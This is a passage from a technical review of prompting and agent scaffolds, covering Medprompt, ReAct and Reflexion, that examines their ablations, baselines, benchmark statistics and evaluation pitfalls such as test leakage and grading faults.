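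On GSM8K, Google's table compared 94.4% for Ultra, from a vote over 32 samples, with 92.0% for GPT-4. Microsoft reported 95.3% for GPT-4 with no examples in the prompt, so Ultra did not lead even with the extra samples.

### What each part of Medprompt added

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced Medprompt and tested its parts one at a time. In preparation, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question in a training set, and a program discards the chains that end in a wrong answer. For each exam question, the program then does the following:

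1. It finds the five most similar training questions by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. It puts those five questions into the prompt with GPT-4's own chains and answers.
3. It calls GPT-4 five times, with the answer options in a new random order each time, and takes a majority vote. The shuffling counters any preference for a position, such as option A.

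The ablation, a test that adds the parts in sequence, used MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* lists the score at each step:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Calls | Accuracy | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1 | 81.7% | |
| Random examples | 1 | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Random examples with self-written chains | 1 | 87.3% | 3.4 |
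| Similar examples with self-written chains | 1 | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| The same, with a vote over shuffled options | 5 | 90.2% | 1.8 |

The steps before the vote produced most of the 8.5-point gain and used one call per question. The paper's headline gain of 9 points is consistent with measuring from an older baseline, a five-shot score of 81.4% from an earlier study. Medprompt scored 6.3 points higher than prompting with random examples did in the ablation.

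The largest step, the self-written chains, adds reasoning to the examples, and GPT-4 imitates them by reasoning before it answers, which uses more output tokens. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples would have separated these two effects, but the sequence doesn't include one. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, included such a prompt when it rebuilt Medprompt's parts around Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt scored 64.03%, higher than every variant with examples. Reasoning therefore helped that small model while the examples did not, though GPT-4 may differ.

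The source of the chains of thought also matters. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% using chains written by medical experts and 86.9% using its own. Nori and colleagues note that GPT-4's chains were longer and more detailed, so length may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for choosing examples by similarity is weaker. The 1.1-point gain amounts to 14 questions, and its unpaired standard error would be about 1.3 points. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, ran Medprompt with similar and random examples on three newer models, and neither choice was consistently better. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 50.7% at choosing diagnostic tests but fell from 71.1% to 56.0% at listing possible diagnoses. The study had only 36 clinical cases and set aside about 30% of them as examples, so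 these changes are imprecise.

Retrieved examples can also lower accuracy by making the prompt longer. In one setting of *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, which brought the prompt back to its original length, restored accuracy to about 68.1%.

Nori and colleagues call their step-by-step figures approximate because each depends on the order in which the parts were added. They mention Shapley values as a sounder method, which would average a part's contribution over every possible order. Four parts allow 24 orders and up to 16 combinations, and the ablation tested five of those combinations. They reached their best MedQA score, 90.6%, by raising the number of examples from 5 to 20 and the number of votes from 5 to 11 at the same time, so it is unclear which change produced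 the extra 0.4 points.

### Shots on newer models

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested Medprompt's parts separately on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With no examples in the prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. Adding five examples significantly lowered its MedQA score over three runs, and examples lowered scores on average across the medical benchmarks. But taking a majority vote over its answers with the options shuffled raised the score on every benchmark.

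Most later tests show that examples add little to strong models' performance on familiar question types. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Eight examples seemed to help on GSM8K because of a fault in the scoring. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, but the scoring program took the last number in the output. Models given examples learned to end with the answer, where the program could read it. With the scoring corrected, prompts without examples did as well or better in most settings, however the examples were chosen. Older or weaker models such as Llama 2 7B still clearly benefited from examples.

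Other results suggest that examples mainly convey a format or a general approach. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave models eight examples on easy logic questions. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 96.5% to 98.0% for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. Corrupting all eight examples barely changed either gain.

Reasoning seems to replace much of what examples supply. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) varied both for GPT-5, on a test of predicting which of two research ideas would work better:

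| Reasoning effort | No shots | Three shots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% | +0.24 |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% | −0.58 |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% | −0.69 |

Higher effort added about 3 points in either column, while the examples changed little. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) found a larger contrast when models graded texts by difficulty. The first example per class raised the rank correlation with the true levels by 0.080 for models that answered directly and by 0.016 for models with built-in reasoning. The two gains were much closer on exact accuracy, so the contrast depends partly on the metric.

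Examples can also change how long a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on an open base model, reports that examples with longer solutions generally raised MATH-500 scores. Its evaluation omitted examples on harder problems, where they can lead the model to write solutions that are too short. Two evaluations with the same number of shots can therefore still differ in how many tokens the model generates.

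No single number of shots, or examples in the prompt, suits every model. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics using 0 to 8 examples. Two models did best with no examples, two with a pair, and one with eight. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with one example, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. Dwivedi and Soni always listed the examples by topic, which may have contributed to the fall, because the order of examples can change accuracy considerably.

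Examples are still essential when they contain information the question lacks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out a hidden map of connected words and predict a word two steps away. GPT-6.1-Terra, with its reasoning switched off, exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 examples, and all three closed models tested improved substantially.

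### Why the comparison needs a full grid

Shots and samples are separate factors, and the effect of one can depend on the level of the other. In the self-consistency experiments on GSM8K, eight shots added 13.5 points to PaLM-540B's single-chain score but only 5.2 to its 40-sample vote. The difference is the interaction:

**interaction = (both − samples only) − (shots only − neither) = 5.2 − 13.5 = −8.3 points**

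An experimenter who changes shots and samples together cannot calculate this term, and neither can one who adds them in a single fixed order.

Comparing two models at two shot settings and two sample counts takes eight scores, or sixteen if the experimenter also tests with and without chain of thought. The selection rule has to be the same for both models at the same settings, since it alone decided whether Ultra or GPT-4 led with 32 chains. When the leader changes with the settings, anyone claiming that one model is better has to name the procedure.

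The grid needs fewer samples than its size suggests. At each shot setting, one set of 32 samples per question also supplies the scores for every smaller number of samples, because the experimenter can draw random subsets, as Mirzaei did. But each extra shot setting needs a new set of samples, and the examples add input tokens to every call. In a five-shot vote over 32 samples, the model processes the five examples 32 times unless the provider caches them.

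## ReAct: interleaved reasoning, worked examples and tools

ReAct is a scaffold in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a cupboard in a simulated house. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported that the scaffold beat specially trained agents by 34 percentage points on household chores and by 10 on online shopping. ReAct adds tools, written thoughts between actions, and worked examples of both to a plain model call. Later experiments suggest that its success on household chores depends heavily on the examples. The thoughts usually help there too, but they don't need to be interleaved with the actions. On a small customer-service test in 2026, ReAct did worse than simpler scaffolds.

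### The loop

At each step the model reads everything that has happened so far and writes a thought, an action or both. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the prompt and influences later steps. Formally, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts the model could write.

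For questions about facts, the model has three commands. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, *lookup* finds the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer. One worked example asks about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The question is how high the land lies in the area that its eastern sector extends into. In shortened form, the trace runs:

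| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find where the eastern sector extends, then that area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look it up | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
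| 4 | The American one is needed | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

Yao and colleagues wrote such traces by hand and made their baseline prompts by deleting parts of them. Deleting the thoughts gives an action-only prompt called Act. Deleting the actions and observations gives an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting everything but the question and answer gives a direct-answer prompt. All four prompts contain the same example questions, so the number of examples is the same in each.

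### What the tools added

The tests of factual knowledge used PaLM-540B, with six worked examples in the prompt for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, in which the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

| Method | Tools | Thoughts | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes | 29.4% | 56.3% |
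| Act | Yes | No | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | No | Yes | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | When needed | Yes | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if ReAct gives no answer | Yes | Yes | 35.1% | 62.0% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 2 points below a single chain of thought and 6 below self-consistency. On FEVER, it beat a single chain of thought by 4.6 points and self-consistency by 0.5. True and false claims in FEVER may differ only in a small detail, which ReAct can check by searching.

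The first four rows cover every combination of tools and thoughts. Adding tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 3.0 points without thoughts and by 2.0 with them, but raised the FEVER score by 1.8 and 4.6. Thoughts therefore improved the effect of tools by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 2.8 on FEVER. This fits Yao and colleagues' argument that reasoning and acting support each other, but the effect is small. In a separate run on 500 HotpotQA questions, PaLM-540B scored 29.4% with ReAct, compared with the 27.4% used here. The standard error of one score on 500 questions is about 2 points.

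To see why ReAct scored below chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces from each method. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and a common one was a loop in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% followed a search that found nothing useful. Invented facts caused 56% of chain of thought's failures. Invented facts or reasoning also led to 14% of its correct answers, compared with 6% of ReAct's. Without those answers, both methods would score 25% to 26%. The search tool was deliberately weak, so a better one might have put ReAct ahead.

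The combined methods are better evidence that tools add something that more samples do not, because they matched the 21-sample vote with only three to five sampled chains. ReAct stopped after at most seven steps on HotpotQA, so if each step takes one call, a combination with five samples needs at most 12 calls. However, this counts calls, not tokens, and each ReAct call processes the examples and the retrieved text again.

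### What the thoughts added

ALFWorld's household games and WebShop, a simulated online shop, have no version without tools because their tasks consist of actions. Comparing ReAct with Act in these environments measures only the effect of adding thoughts. The tools and examples match, but ReAct uses more tokens because the thoughts are extra text.

In WebShop, the model has to buy a product that fits an instruction, such as a nightstand with a nickel finish for under $140. With one example in the prompt, PaLM-540B met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests with ReAct and 30.1% with Act, a difference of about three standard errors. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human sessions reached 29.1%, and human experts reached 59.6%.

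For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote three examples for each of six types of chore. They put two in the prompt at a time, in either order, which gave six prompts per type. They ran each on 134 games.

| Method | Average of six prompts | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 48% | 53% |
| Act | About 35% (inferred) | 45% |

The headline lead of 34 points is the gap between ReAct's best prompt, at 71%, and the best of eight runs of BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per type of chore. Picking the best prompt by its score on the test games inflates the result, so ReAct's average of 57% is a fairer estimate. Yao and colleagues give no average for Act, but they report that ReAct scored 62% higher on average in relative terms, which implies an average of about 35% for Act. By that estimate, the thoughts added about 22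 points.

ReAct's worst prompt scored 48%, higher than Act's best prompt. But the choice and order of the two examples shifted ReAct's score by 23 points, about as much as adding thoughts did.

The restricted version allowed thoughts only about the current goal and subgoal, not about where an object was likely to be or whether a subgoal was complete. The average fell by 9 points, which suggests that the content of the thoughts matters as well as their presence.

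### Moving and replacing the thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion by altering the ALFWorld examples while keeping the games the same. Their main changes were:

- Thoughts first: each example presents all its thoughts together before the first action.
- Placebo: a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step replaces the useful thoughts.
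- Mistakes: the examples include two failed actions and give no guidance on what to do next.
- Synonyms: the examples use 36 different names for objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game keeps the original names.
- Other chores: one or both examples come from a different type of chore.

The success rates were:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
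|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts first | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Placebo | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Mistakes | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| One from another chore | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both from another chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's performance to the similarity between the examples and the task, and conclude that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains it. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) repeat these conclusions in a journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, which adds WebShop and three more models.

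The evidence against interleaving is fairly good, at least for ALFWorld. Putting the thoughts first raised the two GPT-3.5 models' scores by 17 and 19 points, each about three standard errors by an unpaired calculation. Claude's score fell by 6.6 points, which could easily be chance. Claude and GPT-4 played only 60 games each, so 6.6 points is four games, and the standard error of a difference is 8 or 9 points.

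Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that ALFWorld also suits early planning because nothing changes unless the agent acts. In the Colorado example, by contrast, the model could not have known it would have to choose between two regions until its second search, for "High Plains", showed that the name was ambiguous.

The claim about content is weaker. With placebo thoughts, Claude fell from 34 wins in 60 games to 18, a drop of about three standard errors, so content mattered for at least one model. But Claude scored 53.3% when the examples showed mistakes and gave no forward guidance. Its results are therefore better evidence that useless thoughts do harm than that good thoughts help. The study did not include an action-only condition, which would have tested this directly.

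The original ReAct prompt also performed unusually badly in this study. Three of the four models scored below 48%, which was PaLM-540B's score with its worst prompt in the original paper. In that paper, an older GPT-3 model scored 78.4% with PaLM's best prompt. The format may be part of the problem. After a thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo's next action was invalid 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 Instruct's 40% of the time. Moving the thoughts to the front may have helped these models by giving them fewer chances to make that error. If so, the improvement would be weak evidence about the value of reasoning.

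### A test with working baselines

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison on the same 134 games, with models that performed better on the task. They tested an agent without thoughts, one that planned only at the first step, ReAct, and their own method, ReflAct. In ReflAct, the model describes its current situation in relation to the goal before each action, instead of reasoning about the next move.

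| Backbone | No thoughts | Plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

ReAct's thoughts added between 7.5 and 27.6 points, and a single plan at the start did at least as well. This supports Verma and colleagues' claim about interleaving but not their claim about the value of thoughts. Interleaving did help the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in another environment, ScienceWorld, which is a text simulation of school science. The model succeeded on 27.5% of tasks with ReAct, 14.7% with an initial plan and 14.2% with no thoughts.

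ReflAct beat ReAct by 2.3 to 31.4 points, which is further evidence that content matters. However, Kim and colleagues designed ReflAct, so extra prompt tuning may explain part of the lead.

They also measured how a thought changes the next action. Thoughts reduced the average entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's choice of action from 1.23 to 0.30, meaning that the model spread its probability less widely across actions. When they inserted different thoughts at the same point in one game, a relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while wrong thoughts made unsuitable ones more likely. This helps explain why ReAct and the agent without thoughts each won some games that the other lost.

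### What the examples added

The strongest result in Verma and colleagues' study is that success rates fell to between 0% and 6.6% when both examples came from another chore. Claude went from 34 wins to 4, a drop far larger than chance could explain. Moving the thoughts to the front did not prevent the drop, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with that prompt.

One possible explanation is that the examples show the exact wording of commands, and a model that has never seen the command for heating food may be unable to guess it. But two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, success fell from 52% to 9%, although the second object needs only the same commands again. When the examples showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, and the task was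 only to put one somewhere, success fell from 18% to 0%.

One relevant example was enough for some models. When one of the two examples came from another chore, Claude scored 60% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.3%, both slightly above their scores with the original prompt, but GPT-3.5 Instruct succeeded less than half as often. With synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never succeeded, perhaps because the game did not recognise names it copied from the examples, while the scores of GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude changed little.

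These results show that a ReAct score on ALFWorld partly measures how well someone chose the examples. An agent that meets an unfamiliar chore would not have that help. Verma and colleagues suggest that the models were merely copying, but the results do not show this. A model can need a demonstration of the task and still benefit from reasoning about it, and the tests of whether thoughts help all used examples of the right chore.

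### Newer models on customer service

Evaluators still use ReAct loops as a baseline for frontier models, but ReAct's written thoughts may no longer help models that already use tools well. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compared the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a company's database. In the *tool calling* scaffold, the model returns structured requests in its provider's format, and the *few-shot* scaffold adds worked examples. In *Act*, the model writes its actions as text, and *ReAct* adds written thoughts. Each model attempted the same 15 retail tasks once with each scaffold.

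| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Total solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 31 |
| Few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 28 |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 29 |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 21 |

ReAct came last with all three models. The fairest comparison is with Act, which had the same tools and solved eight more attempts, so the thoughts seem to have lowered ReAct's score here. Error handling does not obviously explain the low score, since the tool-calling scaffold ends the episode if the model writes a malformed request, while the ReAct scaffold lets the model continue.

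The sample of 15 tasks is too small to settle the matter. The largest gap, 26.7 points between tool calling and ReAct for GPT-4o, amounts to four tasks. GPT-4o did better with tool calling on six tasks and with ReAct on two, which gives p = 0.29, and even a 7–1 split would have given p = 0.07. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tool-calling run for Claude Sonnet with the same settings, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. The agreement among the three models is more suggestive than any single gap, but they all attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

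Grading faults can also produce a gap between scaffolds. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard scored a tool-calling scaffold and a general-purpose agent differently. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced this gap to episodes that the leaderboard had never graded. When those episodes were graded by the same rule, the two scaffolds tied overall.

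### When the examples contain the test

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the airline demonstrations used by tau-bench's few-shot scaffold included tasks from the test set. The final scores alone would not have revealed the overlap. They found it only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to search the agents' logs, and they discarded every result from that scaffold.

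The known overlap is in the airline file, and Zhang and colleagues used retail tasks, so it does not affect their comparison of ReAct with Act or tool calling. They still advise caution with the few-shot results. The retail examples gave no visible advantage, since the few-shot scaffold solved 28 attempts and tool calling solved 31.

Leakage, where a prompt's examples include the test tasks themselves, is the extreme form of example similarity. Giving the baseline the same leaked examples would not fix the comparison, since both systems could then score well by copying. Before running a scaffold, an experimenter should search its prompt files for test tasks. Testing the scaffold with examples from the same type of task, with examples from a different type, and with no examples would then show how much of its score depends on the examples.

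## Reflexion: retries and knowledge of failure

When a ReAct agent fails a task, it carries nothing over to its next attempt. The Reflexion scaffold has the model write down what went wrong and read its notes before trying again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) reported that it raised scores by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, 20 on HotpotQA and 11 on HumanEval.

Reflexion also tells the agent that its attempt failed and lets it try again. Later experiments suggest that these two advantages explain much of its gain over a single attempt. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent without notes the same failure signal and number of attempts. Reflexion scored 1.5 points higher than this agent on ALFWorld and 1 point lower on HotpotQA. It did much better with one newer model on a shopping task. Reflection seems most useful when the feedback identifies a specific defect.

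### The loop

Reflexion repeats five steps:

1. The model attempts the task with an ordinary scaffold, such as ReAct or a chain of thought.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be an answer key, a simple rule, a set of tests or the model itself.
3. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short diagnosis with advice for next time.
4. The program stores this reflection in a memory that holds the latest one to three.
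5. The model attempts the task again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, went to another desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent noted where the lamp was, and on the second attempt it went straight to the right desk and finished the task.

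The signal, the number of attempts and the baseline differed between benchmarks:

| | ALFWorld | HotpotQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure signal | A rule that detects loops and attempts of over 30 actions, or the model's own judgement | Comparison with the correct answer | Up to six tests that the model wrote |
| Attempts | 12 rounds of retries | Until three failures in a row | Two, with the published code's settings |
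| Baseline | ReAct with the same resets but no reflection | ReAct with retries | One program |
| Baseline score | About 75% (inferred) | 39% | 80.1% |
| Reflexion score | 97% | 51% | 91.0% |

The HotpotQA scores are for GPT-4 on 100 questions. The 20-point headline gain is larger than GPT-4's because the benefit varied by model, and an older GPT-3 model rose from 30% to 55%.

Like Reflexion, the ALFWorld baseline could start again after a failure, so extra attempts alone don't explain Reflexion's 22-point advantage. The baseline's score stopped rising between the sixth and seventh trials, while Reflexion's kept improving. The HotpotQA baseline could retry too, but Shinn and colleagues report that it never solved a question it had failed at first, even at a temperature of 0.7. The HumanEval baseline had only one attempt, so extra attempts could explain some of the 11-point difference there.

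### The programming results

HumanEval is the fairest of the three benchmarks in one respect, because the model wrote its own tests and never saw the ones used for grading. Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score on 40 hard LeetCode problems from 7.5% to 15.0%, or from three problems to six. But on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to bad tests, which the model wrote itself. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop stopped at a wrong program far more often on MBPP. Of the programs that failed them, 59% were correct on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval, and each of these mistaken failures prompted the model to rewrite a correct program.

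An ablation on 50 difficult HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust, separates the tests from the reflection:

| Version of the scaffold | Own tests | Written reflection | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one program | No | No | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection lowered the score by 8 points without tests and raised it by 8 with them. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and introduced errors. This pattern makes sense, but each 8-point difference is only four problems. Even if full Reflexion solved every problem that the version without reflection solved, plus four more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

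The ablation also lacks an important baseline, a plain retry, in which the model discards its failed program and writes a new one. The version without reflection instead revised its failed program with access to the test results.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

On HotpotQA, Reflexion checked each answer against the answer key to decide whether to try again. This is oracle feedback, which someone asking a real question would not have. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this feedback contributes. Models answered a question, criticised the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct label. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

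| Backbone and benchmark | First answer | Label stops the loop | Model decides, one round | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
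| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in all six rows with the label and fell in all six after two rounds without it. The difference was largest on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that its wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

Stopping on the correct label can only raise the score, because it protects every right answer from revision. Let A be the accuracy before a round, r the share of wrong answers that the round fixes and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is:

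**with the label: A + (1 − A)r**

**without the label: A + (1 − A)r − Ad**

The first expression is never less than A, however poor the critique. The second exceeds A only if d is less than r(1 − A)/A. GPT-4 starts at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it has about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A round that fixed half the wrong answers would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the right ones.

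Random guessing would also benefit from the label. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong first answer, two different guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-criticism. GPT-4 would rise from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it actually reached. The gains with the label are therefore weak evidence that the models understood their mistakes.

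The losses without the label are clearest for GPT-3.5, which answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions. The wording of the review prompt also matters. GPT-4 Turbo's first answers scored 91.5% on GSM8K, and after one round of review with three different prompts it scored between 88.0% and 91.0%. Some of those differences could be due to chance.

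These experiments test self-criticism on reasoning questions, where the model gets no new information. Reflection could still help when a test or an environment reports what happened. Mirzaei tested the small model that had accepted all its own answers and found that forcing it to reflect without such a report put its score below the baseline.

### Getting another attempt

With a reliable failure signal, plain retries can reach pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. A model that solves a task 30% of the time succeeds 51% of the time with two attempts and 83% with five. Reflections help only if they raise the success rate above these figures.

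Kapoor and colleagues compared Reflexion on HumanEval with three simple baselines, all of which use the example tests in the task description:

- Retry is the baseline described earlier, with up to five calls to GPT-4 per task. The temperature stays at 0, but the output still varies a little between calls.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
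- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

They also tested LATS, which searches a tree of candidate programs. It writes several programs at each step, tests them, reflects on the failures and expands the more promising branches. Each method ran five times on all 164 tasks:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Mean cost of a run |
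|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Retry | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |

Reflexion scored 4.2 points lower than plain retrying and cost 55% more. LATS scored 5 points lower than warming and cost about 55 times as much. On average, neither agent scored higher than a single call to the model.

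The ranges show the variation between runs and are not confidence intervals. Reflexion's best run scored below the worst retry run. If the two methods were equally good, five runs of one would all beat five runs of the other less than 1% of the time, so sampling luck is an unlikely explanation. The ranges for Reflexion and a single call overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that reflection made results worse than a single call. The ranges for retry and warming also overlap, and LATS's best run scored slightly above the worst retry run. These ranges don't show how the methods would compare on other tasks, and 4.2 points is about seven tasks.

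The comparison also isn't matched for feedback or attempts. The baselines used the example tests supplied with each task, while Reflexion's code has the model write its own tests, which can be wrong. Better tests could explain part of the retry advantage. The baselines also had up to five attempts, while Reflexion was limited to two iterations. The experiment still shows that a buyer could get higher accuracy for less money without reflection.

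Reflexion did worse in a check with GPT-4's June 2023 version, scoring 80.2%, compared with 86.5% for one call, 88.8% for retry and 90.6% for warming. This time even its best run, at 82.3%, was below the worst single-call run, at 84.8%. LATS scored 83.5% in a run that cost $360. Neither GPT-4 version reproduced Reflexion's 91.0% from the original paper, where the GPT-4 baseline was lower, at 80.1%.

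In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) let every method retry after a wrong answer and compared them at equal dollar cost. They tested a plain prompt, chain of thought, Reflexion and the search method Tree of Thoughts on HumanEval, HotpotQA and Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24. Chain of thought did best on all three within the budget, and it solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o mini. But they add that Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts would overtake the simple methods on HumanEval with a larger budget, so the ranking may not hold at other costs.

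### Replications and their baselines

In Reflexion's defense, many environments do report failure. A program crashes, a proof checker rejects a step, or a simulated household shows that a chore is unfinished. HumanEval also leaves little room to show a benefit, because GPT-4 failed only about 17 of its 164 tasks on the first call. Kapoor and colleagues leave open the possibility that reflection helps on harder programming tasks.

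Recent reruns of Reflexion all involve a failure signal, but only some have a matched baseline. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the HotpotQA and HumanEval experiments before testing a version with several critics. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) included a "Reflexion-only" agent in a study of ALFWorld. Bai and colleagues designed their comparison to isolate the effect of the reflections.

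| Rerun | Benchmark and backbone | Baseline | Reflexion | Same attempts? | Same feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 32% | 44% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ozer and colleagues | HumanEval, GPT-4 | 81.7% | 89.4% | No, one against two | No |
| Kadu and Krishnan | ALFWorld, GPT-5 | 46.3% | 53.0% | Yes, one each | No |
| Kadu and Krishnan | ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 35.1% | 42.5% | Yes, one each | No |
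| Bai and colleagues | ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini | 74.6% | 76.1% | Yes, up to six | Yes |
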